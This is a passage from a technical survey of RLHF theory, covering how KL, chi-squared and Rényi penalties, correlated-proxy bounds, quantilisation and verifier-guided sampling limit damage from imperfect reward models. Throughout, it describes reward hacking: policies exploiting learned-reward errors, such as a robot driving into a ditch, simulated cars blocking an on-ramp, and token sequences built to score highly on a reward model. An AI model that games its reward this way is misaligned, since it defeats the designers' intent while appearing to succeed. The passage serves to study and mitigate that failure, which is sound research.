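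$$\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{d(y)}=\frac{e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{\mathbb E_d\big[e^{\hat r/\beta}\big]}.$$

If the learned rewards lie within a range $R$, no density ratio exceeds $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to discard policies before learning begins, since a policy that exceeds it cannot be optimal.

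A $\chi^2$ penalty gives a much lower limit. For small departures from the base model, KL is about half of $\chi^2$, so a penalty of $\frac\beta2\chi^2$ costs about as much as $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The best policy then has the density ratio $w(y)=\max(0,(\hat r(y)-\lambda)/\beta)$, which the $\chi^2$-based sampling algorithm described earlier also uses. These ratios average 1 over the base model's responses, so $\lambda$ is at least $\mathbb E_d[\hat r]-\beta$, and therefore

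$$w(y)\;\le\;1+\frac{\max\hat r-\mathbb E_d[\hat r]}{\beta}\;\le\;1+\frac R\beta.$$

With the same numbers, the $\chi^2$ penalty limits the ratio to 11. The error in a policy's learned return is at most $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_2$ is the root-mean-square reward error and $C$ is at most the largest ratio. This guarantee is informative if $\varepsilon_2$ is below 0.0067 under the KL penalty, or below 0.30 under the $\chi^2$ penalty.

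The delivery robot example shows the difference. The robot's reward model gives 0.5 to the road, 0.8 to the footpath and 1 to the ditch, whose true reward is 0.

| Penalty | $\beta$ | Road | Footpath | Ditch | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| KL | 0.1 | 29.6% | 65.5% | 4.9% | 0.67 |
| KL | 0.03 | 0.005% | 11.2% | 88.8% | 0.09 |
| $\chi^2$ | 0.1 | 62.8% | 36.6% | 0.6% | 0.61 |
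| $\chi^2$ | 0.03 | 0% | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.79 |

The best possible return is 0.8, but no KL penalty gets the robot above 0.68, because any weight small enough to move it off the road also sends it into the ditch. The learned reward is 0.2 higher for the ditch than for the footpath. At $\beta=0.03$, this difference makes the ditch's density ratio 786 times the footpath's under the KL penalty, but only 1.7 times under the $\chi^2$ penalty.

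### What the penalty costs

A penalty can also keep a policy away from good responses. If the base model gives good responses with probability $p$ and no density ratio exceeds $M$, the trained policy gives them with probability at most $Mp$. Suppose the reward model is perfect, with a reward of 1 for good responses and 0 for all others, and $\beta=0.1$:

| Good responses from the base model | After training with KL | After training with $\chi^2$ |
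|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 0.0011% |

A smaller $\beta$ fixes this but weakens the protection. A policy that gives only good responses has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$, so the penalised policy falls short of it by at most $\beta\log(1/p)$. If $p$ is one in a million, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires $\beta\le0.0072$, which raises the limit on the density ratio to about $10^{60}$.

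Any method that mostly gives good responses must allow ratios of about $1/p$. The guarantee from $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_2$ then requires $\varepsilon_2<\sqrt p$. If only one of $n$ equally likely responses is good, that means $\varepsilon_2<1/\sqrt n$, so the reward model must again be more accurate in larger environments.

### Faster rates for the penalised objective

The KL penalty also changes how reward errors translate into losses. Zhao, Ye and colleagues measure a policy by its true reward minus the penalty, and compare it with the best policy on that measure. The shortfall is then at most

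$$\frac1\beta\;\mathbb E_{\pi'}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the penalised policy for some blend of the learned and true rewards. The error enters squared because the penalised objective has a smooth peak. A small reward error moves the policy slightly off the peak, and near a peak the loss grows with the square of the distance. Without a penalty, a tiny error can make the policy jump from one response to another.

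With $\beta=0.1$ and a root-mean-square error of 0.01 under $\pi'$, the shortfall is at most 0.001. The basic bound, which adds the errors for the two policies separately, would allow a shortfall of 0.02. The mean squared error of a fitted reward model shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ labels, so reducing the shortfall to $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ labels instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can in general use fewer labels than the smaller of these two numbers, up to factors that depend on the reward class.

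The error under $\pi'$ differs from the error on the base model's data. The first stage of the two-stage method described earlier therefore brings the worst-case reward error below $\beta$. After that, $\pi'$ is at most $e^4\approx55$ times as likely to produce any given response as the improved policy that supplies the second stage's responses.

The faster rate does not hold for the true reward alone. Coming within $\epsilon$ of a policy that gives only good responses requires $\beta$ to be about $\epsilon/\log(1/p)$. Then $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ becomes $\log(1/p)/\epsilon^2$, which removes the advantage.

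Huang, Li and colleagues prove that any policy that does nearly as well as the best one on the penalised objective must also cover it. If the shortfall is $g$, the best policy's average coverage coefficient relative to the other policy is at most about $1+e^{2R/\beta}g/\beta$. Without a penalty there is no such bound, because two policies can be almost equally good yet always give different responses, which makes their density ratios infinite. From this bound they derive a learning rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, with no factor for the number of states, once the policies that collected the data are good enough. However, with $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, $e^{2R/\beta}$ is about 485 million, so the coefficient is sure to be below 2 only when $g$ is below $2\times10^{-10}$.

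### Rewards that correlate with the true reward

A designer who cannot bound the reward error may still believe that the learned reward correlates with the true one in ordinary situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee from this belief in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the two rewards have a correlation $\rho>0$ over the state-action pairs that a base policy visits. The rewards may differ by any amount where the base policy rarely goes. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training on the learned reward produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

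Let $z$ and $\hat z$ be the true and learned rewards after shifting and scaling, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy's occupancy $d$. The combination $\hat z-\rho z$ also has mean 0, and its variance is $1+\rho^2-2\rho^2=1-\rho^2$. For any other policy $\pi$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\hat z-\rho z]=\sum_{s,a}(d^\pi-d)(\hat z-\rho z)\;\le\;\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d)}.$$

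Rearranging this gives their theorem:

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[z]\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\hat z]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d)}\Big).$$

The left side is the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, so the policy has improved if the right side is positive. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the learned return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the learned reward. The number of states does not appear in the bound or in this training objective.

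For the delivery robot, $\rho=0.94$. The theorem guarantees that always taking the footpath gains at least 0.19 over the logged behaviour, and the true gain is 0.27. For always taking the ditch, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.55, and the true loss is 0.53. The policy that maximises the penalised objective takes the footpath on 97% of trips and the ditch on 3%, and its true return is about 0.78.

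The formula requires knowing $\rho$, but a sample of a hundred trips will usually miss the ditch. The two rewards then agree perfectly in the sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

The guarantee can also be too cautious. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one task in which some policy improves both rewards but the right side of the theorem is never positive, and another in which maximising the right side leads to the best policy. The largest gain the theorem can guarantee is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times a factor that rises with the correlation, from 0.27 at $\rho=0.5$ to 0.63 at $\rho=0.9$.

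### Penalising states as well as actions

The penalty in standard RLHF compares action probabilities, whereas the theorem compares occupancies. In a long task, two policies can have similar action probabilities but very different occupancies. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and, at each step, the base policy has a 1% chance of moving it to a bad state from which it can't return. A trained policy with a 2% chance has nearly the same action probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.004 in the good state. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's share of discounted time in the good state falls from 50% to 34%.

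Laidlaw and colleagues use a task like this to prove that, for any standard divergence between action distributions and any penalty strength, there is a task where a policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true return than the base policy. The distinction disappears for a chatbot's single response, as it does for coverage. They expect it to return when language models learn from conversations of several turns or from using tools.

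Penalising occupancies takes more work because an occupancy has no simple formula. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the current policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. Its output estimates the density ratio, and training lowers the reward where that ratio is high. They tested the method in simulators for traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. A fifth test used RLHF, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the learned reward. The table gives the median true return over five runs, with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

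| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Learned reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$ on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| $\chi^2$ on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
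| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did far worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the learned reward was average speed, and the trained cars blocked an on-ramp to keep highway traffic moving freely. The occupancy penalties clearly helped with insulin dosing, where the action penalties had no benefit. In RLHF, the difference between the KL and $\chi^2$ penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

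Penalties that keep the policy near its data can also limit how much it improves. In the pandemic results, training on the true reward improved the return by 9.6, while training with the $\chi^2$ occupancy penalty improved it by only 1.1. All the penalised results also use the penalty weight that gave the highest true return, which a designer could not identify without access to the true reward.

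### The worst reward with a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the guarantee above is loose. They train the policy for the worst case among all true rewards that have correlation $\rho$ with the learned one.

Any such reward has the form $z=\rho\hat z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,u$, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $\hat z$ under the base policy. Let $g=\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\hat z]$ be the policy's gain in learned reward. The first term then contributes $\rho g$. Part of the policy's departure from the base policy, amounting to $g^2$ of the $\chi^2$ divergence, lies in the direction of the learned reward, and $u$ cannot exploit that part. The worst $u$ gives a gain of exactly

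$$\rho g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d)-g^2}.$$

For the robot on the footpath, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.19 to 0.24. For the ditch, it gives a loss of 0.529, which matches the actual loss.

The correlation puts no limit on the true reward in places the base policy never goes, so the guarantee covers only policies that stay away from those places. Liu and colleagues also offer a version for true rewards that are linear in known features. This version narrows the set of possible rewards, and the weights in the worst-case reward show which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

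In their experiments, both versions had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which is unsurprising because both maximise worst-case return. They also had higher average returns and less variation across a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence in their favour.

### When a small KL divergence is no protection

The limit $e^{R/\beta}$ assumes a bounded learned reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study unbounded rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a reward distribution heavy-tailed if the probability that the reward exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

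Suppose the base model's learned reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ (for $t\ge1$), and that the largest values are all errors. A policy can raise the probability of such responses a little and otherwise behave like the base model:

| Threshold $t$ | New share of responses above $t$ | Gain in learned reward | KL | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,500 | 0.00005 | $10^{15}$ |

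The learned reward grows without limit while KL shrinks towards zero. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, it changes by at most 0.01 in the first row and 0.000001 in the second. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed learned reward with a finite mean. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this because, for heavy tails, the logarithm of the density ratio grows more slowly than the reward.

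By contrast, they prove that if error and true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. This can fail without independence. Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except where the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has a standard deviation of 2. The highest learned rewards then come almost entirely from this mediocre range, so the true reward stops improving, even though the reward model is right on average at every level of true reward.

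Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

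Since sampling rarely finds extreme scores, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 1.9 above the Llama model's average. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, but would have a KL divergence of 13.35 because the Llama model almost never produces that sequence. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the best one in 600,000 of the Llama model's responses.

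So these reward models seem safe from the extreme failure, although the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Light tails do not explain why true quality often falls when training goes too far. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward depend on each other, so that responses with large errors also tend to be bad.

Clipping the learned reward prevents the failure, but it can introduce a new error. An agent that trades shares on a clipped reward can receive the same reward for a large loss as for an enormous one, which leaves it no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

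### Rényi penalties

A stronger divergence is the other obvious remedy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in learned reward to $\hat\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a small $\chi^2$ divergence rules out a large gain whenever the learned reward has a finite variance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a whole family of such penalties, the Rényi divergences:

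$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,d)=\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb E_d\Big[\Big(\frac\pi d\Big)^\alpha\Big].$$

The family $D_\alpha$ connects the measures of coverage used so far. It approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1, equals $\log C$ at $\alpha=2$, and approaches $\log C_\infty$ as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Under a fixed upper limit on $D_\alpha$, the best policy's density ratio is proportional to $(\hat r-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ where the learned reward $\hat r$ exceeds some threshold $t$, and zero elsewhere. Above the threshold, the ratio grows linearly with $\hat r-t$ when $\alpha=2$ and as its square root when $\alpha=3$.

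Their main theorem on RLHF applies to rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to scale, for some $\theta>0$. It limits the gain in learned reward to the order of $(D_\alpha+\text{constant})^{1/\theta}$. The limit is weaker for heavier tails, which have a smaller $\theta$. The theorem rules out unbounded inflation of the learned reward, but it does not show that the true reward rises.

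The experiments address that question indirectly. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model's scores and judged the results with a stronger reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the training scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with $\alpha$ from 2 to 10.

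Training a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences produced the same pattern, so heavy tails can also arise without anyone adding them. However, the experiments used the same penalty weight for every $\alpha$, and for any given policy $D_\alpha$ never decreases as $\alpha$ increases. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the penalty's greater strength rather than from its shape.

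### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a method in 2016 that limits the density ratio without a penalty. Like the variant of best-of-N that returns a random response from the top $1/M$, a quantiliser ranks the base policy's options by learned reward and picks at random from the top share $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities. No density ratio exceeds $1/q$, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

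$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[c]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E_d[c]}{q}.$$

If the base policy causes some harm once in a million actions, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ causes it at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the designer does not know what the harm is.

In a one-step task this also limits regret. The quantiliser has the highest learned return of all policies whose density ratios stay within $1/q$. Repeating the derivation of the basic bound for these policies gives

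$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac\varepsilon q,$$

where $\pi^\star$ is any of them. The chosen share $q$ has taken the place of $d_{\min}$. The delivery robot with $q=0.1$ takes the footpath on 99% of trips and the ditch on 1%, for a true return of 0.792. The best policy within the limit earns 0.797, so the regret is 0.005, while the bound is 0.01.

The share $q$ must not be too small, because with $q=0.001$ the robot always takes the ditch. Kwa and colleagues show that if the learned reward's error is independent of the true reward and has much heavier tails than it, selecting ever higher learned rewards eventually brings the true reward back to the base policy's average.

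Everitt and colleagues, whose negative theorems left reward maximisers with almost the largest possible regret, find that quantilisation can help when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Suppose the agent visits all $n$ states, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. They assume that at most a share $\delta$ of the states has a true reward below $\delta$, so at least $(1-\delta)n$ states are good. If $k$ states are corrupt, they make up at most $k/((1-\delta)n)$ of the list. Choosing $\delta=1-\sqrt{k/n}$ gives a long-run regret per step of at most

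$$1-\Big(1-\sqrt{k/n}\Big)^2\;\le\;2\sqrt{k/n}.$$

With two corrupt states among 1,000, the regret is at most 0.087, compared with 0.999 for the agent that maximises observed reward. With two among a million, it is at most 0.003. A larger environment lowers the bound because the agent no longer seeks out the one state with the highest observed reward. The result depends on the same favourable assumptions as the second negative theorem.

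### What the designer has to know

| Method | What it limits | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Every density ratio, to $e^{R/\beta}$ | The range of the learned reward, and roughly how rare good responses are |
| $\chi^2$ penalty | Every density ratio, to $1+R/\beta$ | The same, plus the reward error $\varepsilon_2$ to choose the best $\beta$ |
| Laidlaw and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Loss of true reward relative to the base policy | The correlation of learned and true reward under the base policy |
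| Rényi penalty | Gain in learned reward | How heavy the tails of the learned reward are |
| Quantilisation | Every density ratio, to $1/q$ | That $1/q$ times the base policy's average harm is acceptable |
| Quantilisation with corrupt states | Regret per step | The largest number of corrupt states, and that high rewards are common |

The designer can read the range of the learned reward off the reward model and enforce it by clipping. The designer can also observe the learned reward's tails by sampling, at least in part. Neither the range nor the tails contain any information about the true reward. The correlation and the reward error do, but estimating them requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and that sample is likely to miss the rare, large errors.

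Quantilisation can limit harm without an estimate of the reward error, but only if the base policy's average harm is very low. That is also hard to establish when harmful events are rare. After 1,000 harmless trips, a designer can be 95% confident only that the base policy causes harm on fewer than about 0.3% of trips. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ could then cause harm on up to about 30% of trips.

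## Reward models that score unfinished responses

A reward model that scores only complete responses cannot guide a language model while it is still writing. A process verifier also scores partial responses, so a sampling method can use it to choose each token. This can greatly reduce the computation needed to find good responses, but errors in the scores can multiply from one token to the next.

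*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the saving. A model writes $D$ random binary digits, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Writing complete strings until one is acceptable takes $2^D D$ calls to the model on average. If a perfect verifier checks each digit as it is written and the model retries each wrong one, the average is $2D$ calls. For $D=20$, that is 40 calls instead of 21 million. In another of the paper's tasks, any method without a process verifier needs about $2^{D-1}$ calls.

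### Guided sampling

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study how to sample from an improved policy without training the language model. Their target reweights the base model $d$:

$$\pi_\tau(y)\propto d(y)\,\tau(y).$$

With $\tau=e^{r/\beta}$, the target is the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. In a pass-or-fail task, $\tau$ is 1 for good responses and 0 for others, so the target is the base model restricted to good responses.

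The ideal score for a partial response is its value, the average of $\tau$ over the base model's ways of completing it:

$$V(y_{1:h})=\mathbb E_d\big[\tau(y)\mid y_{1:h}\big].$$

Guided sampling chooses each token with probability proportional to $d(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\,V(y_{1:h})$. If the values are exact, its samples follow the target distribution exactly. The computation it needs depends on how much likelier the target makes any single token, while the computation needed to retry complete responses depends on the density ratio of the whole text.

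Keeping only the highest-scoring partial responses, as beam search does, can fail even when the scores are the exact values of those partial responses. In one example with 40 binary tokens, responses that start with 1 always earn a tiny reward, while those that start with 0 usually earn nothing but occasionally earn a reward of 1. Starting with 1 has the higher average value, so a beam search that keeps half a million candidates discards every response that starts with 0. Its final reward is about 0.000002, while the target's average reward is at least 1/3.

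### How errors multiply

Engineers usually learn the scores $\hat V$ by letting the base model complete many partial responses and fitting the outcomes. Guided sampling then gives a response the probability

$$\hat\pi(y)=d(y)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\hat V(y_{1:h})}{\sum_a d(a\mid y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(y_{1:h-1},a)}.$$

Each denominator is the average score of the possible continuations. With exact values, each denominator equals the previous step's numerator, so everything cancels except $\tau(y)$ and a constant. This cancellation can fail at every step when the scores are learned.

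Suppose $\hat V$ is exact except on partial responses that end in one particular token, which it overrates by a factor of $1+\delta$. If the target gives that token probability $p$, guided sampling makes it $(1+\delta)/(1+\delta p)$ times as likely. For small $p$ this is nearly $1+\delta$, so a response consisting of that token repeated $H$ times becomes almost $(1+\delta)^H$ times as likely as under the target. With $\delta=0.01$ and $H=1{,}000$, the factor is about 21,000.

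Such a response is very rare, so this factor overstates the effect on typical output. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a similar example in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. The base model picks a, b or c at random, and a response is good if it contains no c. The verifier overrates every partial response that ends in a. With an error of 10%, guided sampling writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%:

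| Tokens | How overrepresented the all-a response is | Total variation distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 times | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | $1.6\times10^{20}$ times | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | $10^{202}$ times | 0.98 |

The excess of a's grows in proportion to $H$, while the random variation in their number grows only as $\sqrt H$. The distance therefore grows as $\delta\sqrt H$ until it approaches 1.

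The error in this example changes the mix of responses but doesn't lower the reward, because every response is still good. Other errors do lower the reward. Suppose the tokens are 0 and 1, the base model picks them at random, and the reward is the share of 1s. With $\beta=1/H$, about 73% of the tokens in the target are 1s on average. Now suppose the reward model gives each partial response the true value of the text without its last token. Every score is within a factor of 1.9 of the correct one, but both possible next tokens always get the same score, so guided sampling behaves like the base model and its average reward is 0.5.

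### Erasing tokens at random

The lagging scores still contain useful information, which arrives one token too late. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, can use it because it sometimes erases tokens. It starts with an empty response and repeats two operations:

1. With probability 1/2, leave the response as it is.
2. Otherwise, either add a token $a$, with weight $d(a\mid y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h},a)$, or erase the last token, with weight $\hat V(y_{1:h})$.

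In the lagging example, each time VGB changes an unfinished response, it erases a final 0 with probability 65% and a final 1 with probability 41%.

This corrects the errors because adding and erasing balance in the long run. For any partial or complete response $v$, VGB adds the last token of $v$ as often as it erases it, and both happen in proportion to $d(v)\hat V(v)$. The only possible change to a finished response $y$ is to erase its last token, so the share of time that VGB spends at $y$ is proportional to $d(y)\hat V(y)$. If the final score is exact, meaning $\hat V(y)=\tau(y)$, finished responses appear in exactly the target's proportions. Errors in the partial scores affect only the time spent on unfinished text and the speed of convergence.

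The main theorem assumes an exact final score and partial scores that are all within a factor of $1+\delta$ of the true values. VGB then gets as close to the target as desired after a number of steps of order

$$H^2(1+\delta)^4,$$

up to logarithmic factors. A run may stop at an unfinished response, so getting a finished one can take about $H$ runs, or $H^3$ steps in total. A modification that makes VGB stay longer at finished responses brings the total back to $H^2$. Larger errors in the partial scores cost time but not accuracy. If they are wrong by a factor of 2, the number of steps grows sixteenfold.

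The procedure generalises Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum's 1989 random walk, which uses approximate counts of a problem's solutions to sample them.

If the final score comes from a learned reward model, VGB converges to the target for the learned reward, and the earlier bounds for complete responses apply. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) considers targets proportional to $d(y)V(y)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the guidance. If the logarithm of the score for a complete response is never wrong by more than a small $\delta$, the distribution shifts by an amount of order $\alpha\delta$, which grows with the strength of the guidance but not with the length of the response.

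### What can replace uniform accuracy

Ordinary training does not guarantee that every partial score is within a constant factor of the truth. Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse VGB under the condition that, at every length $h$, the averages of $\hat V/V$ and $V/\hat V$ over the target's partial responses are both at most $1+\delta$. This condition does not require the final score to be exact.

The guarantee is weaker too. After a number of steps of order $H^5(1+\delta)^6/q^4$, VGB covers all but a fraction $q$ of the target's responses, in the sense that it makes none of them more than

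$$\frac{48H(1+\delta)^2}{q}$$

times rarer than the target does. With 100 tokens, $\delta=0.1$ and $q=0.1$, this factor is about 58,000. In a pass-or-fail task, best-of-N on VGB's output, with the true reward, can then nearly match the target's success rate, but $N$ must be roughly as large as the factor.

Three more familiar conditions are not enough:

- **Small average ratios under the base model.** The target may concentrate on text that the base model almost never begins, where the scores can be uninformative without affecting the average. In an example with 100 binary tokens, the average ratio differs from 1 by less than $10^{-15}$. Half of the target's probability is on a single response, but any method that lacks the true outcomes may give it at most once in $2^{50}$ attempts.
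- **Small absolute errors.** True values can be so small that a score of zero is almost exact. If only one of $2^{100}$ responses is good, a verifier can give zero to every response shorter than 51 tokens with an error below $10^{-15}$. Its scores are then useless for the first half of the text.
- **Small mean squared error in $\log\hat V$.** This can fail even if the error is small under both the base model and the target. For complete responses, Huang, Block and colleagues needed only the mean squared error under the base model and moderate coverage. With many tokens, one unusual early token can lead to a region where the scores contain no information.

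The second condition does work if the absolute error is small relative to $V_0$, the base model's average of $\tau$ (its success rate in a pass-or-fail task). If no score is wrong by more than $\delta V_0$, adding $\delta V_0$ to every score satisfies the condition on averages with $2\delta$ in place of $\delta$. This correction requires an estimate of how hard the prompt is for the base model.

Another substitute is consistency, which means that each partial response's score equals the average score of its continuations, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The denominators in the product above then cancel again. If all scores are also within a factor of $1+\delta$ of their true values, plain guided sampling stays within $\sqrt{2\log(1+\delta)}$ of the target in total variation, regardless of response length. Scores computed from the ratio of a trained policy's probabilities to the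 base model's are automatically consistent, but scores fitted by regression usually aren't.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that sampling can take time exponential in the length $T$ unless the size of the inconsistency, called the Bellman error, is small, for instance of order $1/T$. When the error is this small, Sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses in parallel and copies the promising ones, takes only polynomial time. VGB tolerates larger errors at each step because its theorem limits the total error instead, by assuming that the score is within a constant factor of the true value. Without that assumption, an inconsistency of a factor $1+\varepsilon$ per step could accumulate to a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^T$. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives conditions under which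 Sequential Monte Carlo works with a finite number of samples, and proves a limit that applies to all methods of this type.

### Experiments with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model to write balanced strings of round and square brackets, with square brackets four times as common as round ones. When they gave it a beginning almost entirely of round brackets, it completed the string correctly 2.8% of the time. The table compares 3,000 completions from each method, all guided by the same learned verifier.

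| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Guided sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Picking the best candidate for each token was the most accurate method but produced few different answers. VGB kept the variety of guided sampling and made far fewer mistakes, but took 23 times as many steps. The momentum version, which reverses direction less often, needed much less computation. In a second test with 12 unusual beginnings and exact final scores, VGB came closer to the target than guided sampling on all 12, but the momentum version had no clear advantage.

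On the a, b, c task with learned scores, VGB's advantage grew as responses lengthened from five to ten tokens. The results were less decisive when a pretrained model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python code. VGB matched the target's distribution of test lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but did about equally well on the other two measures. In a related test, VGB's accuracy advantage disappeared when the verifier used only the model's internal representation of the last token instead of an average over all tokens.

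The experiments also stopped the program at the first finished response. This saves time but can bias the output, and the theorems do not cover it.

### How far to backtrack

Botta and colleagues tested a simpler rule that erases a fixed number of tokens at once. They also trained a language model on bracket strings and collected unusual beginnings after which its next token had been wrong. When the model tried again from the same place, it completed 33.1% of them correctly. Erasing some tokens once before continuing helped more the further back it went:

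| Tokens erased | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct completions | 33.1% | 36.6% | 43.8% | 59.1% | 79.0% |

In this test, the locations of the errors were known in advance. A one-layer verifier trained on fewer than 900 strings then decided when to backtrack. After each backtrack, the model rewrote the erased tokens, choosing the most likely token at each step. With up to four backtracks of six tokens each, accuracy on the same beginnings reached 92.1%.

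The gain was smaller on 10,000 new beginnings that the researchers had not selected for errors. With nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, backtracking reduced the number of wrong completions from 240 to 179. Without nucleus sampling, the number fell from 462 to 200. When CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote test cases for code, the share that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. This evidence is weak because the 66.0% figure has a standard error of 4.2 points.

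### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

In long tasks, a verifier that rejects right steps makes the model take more attempts, while one that accepts even a small share of wrong steps can make most finished solutions wrong. Suppose half of the steps that a model proposes are right, and the model tries again after each rejection. If the verifier rejects half of the right steps and all of the wrong ones, the average number of attempts per step rises from two to four, but every finished solution is still right. If it instead accepts every right step and 1% of the wrong ones, 0.99% of the accepted steps are wrong, so only 37% of finished 100-step solutions are right.

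This calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent. If the verifier always rejects the only correct next step, retrying doesn't help and the system has to give up.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove separate guarantees for the two kinds of mistake. They assume that, on a share $\gamma$ of problems, the model proposes a right next step with probability at least $\alpha$ after any right beginning. Alone, it might solve an $L$-step problem with probability only $\alpha^L$, or about one in a million for $\alpha=0.5$ and $L=20$. With a learned verifier, the system outputs a wrong solution with probability at most $\epsilon_s$ and answers "I don't know" with probability at most

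$$(1-\gamma)+\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s+\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The rate $\epsilon_s$ depends on how many wrong acceptances the verifier can make while it learns, and $\epsilon_c$ on how many wrong rejections. Both are rates per problem, so they already include all the steps. The theorem assumes that the class of possible verifiers contains a perfect one.

A verifier that must never accept a wrong step can learn very slowly, because it has to reject every step that any remaining candidate rejects. With a million candidates, it can make up to 999,999 mistakes before it learns which one is right. Allowing one wrong acceptance lowers this limit to 1,413 mistakes, and allowing 18 lowers it to 19.

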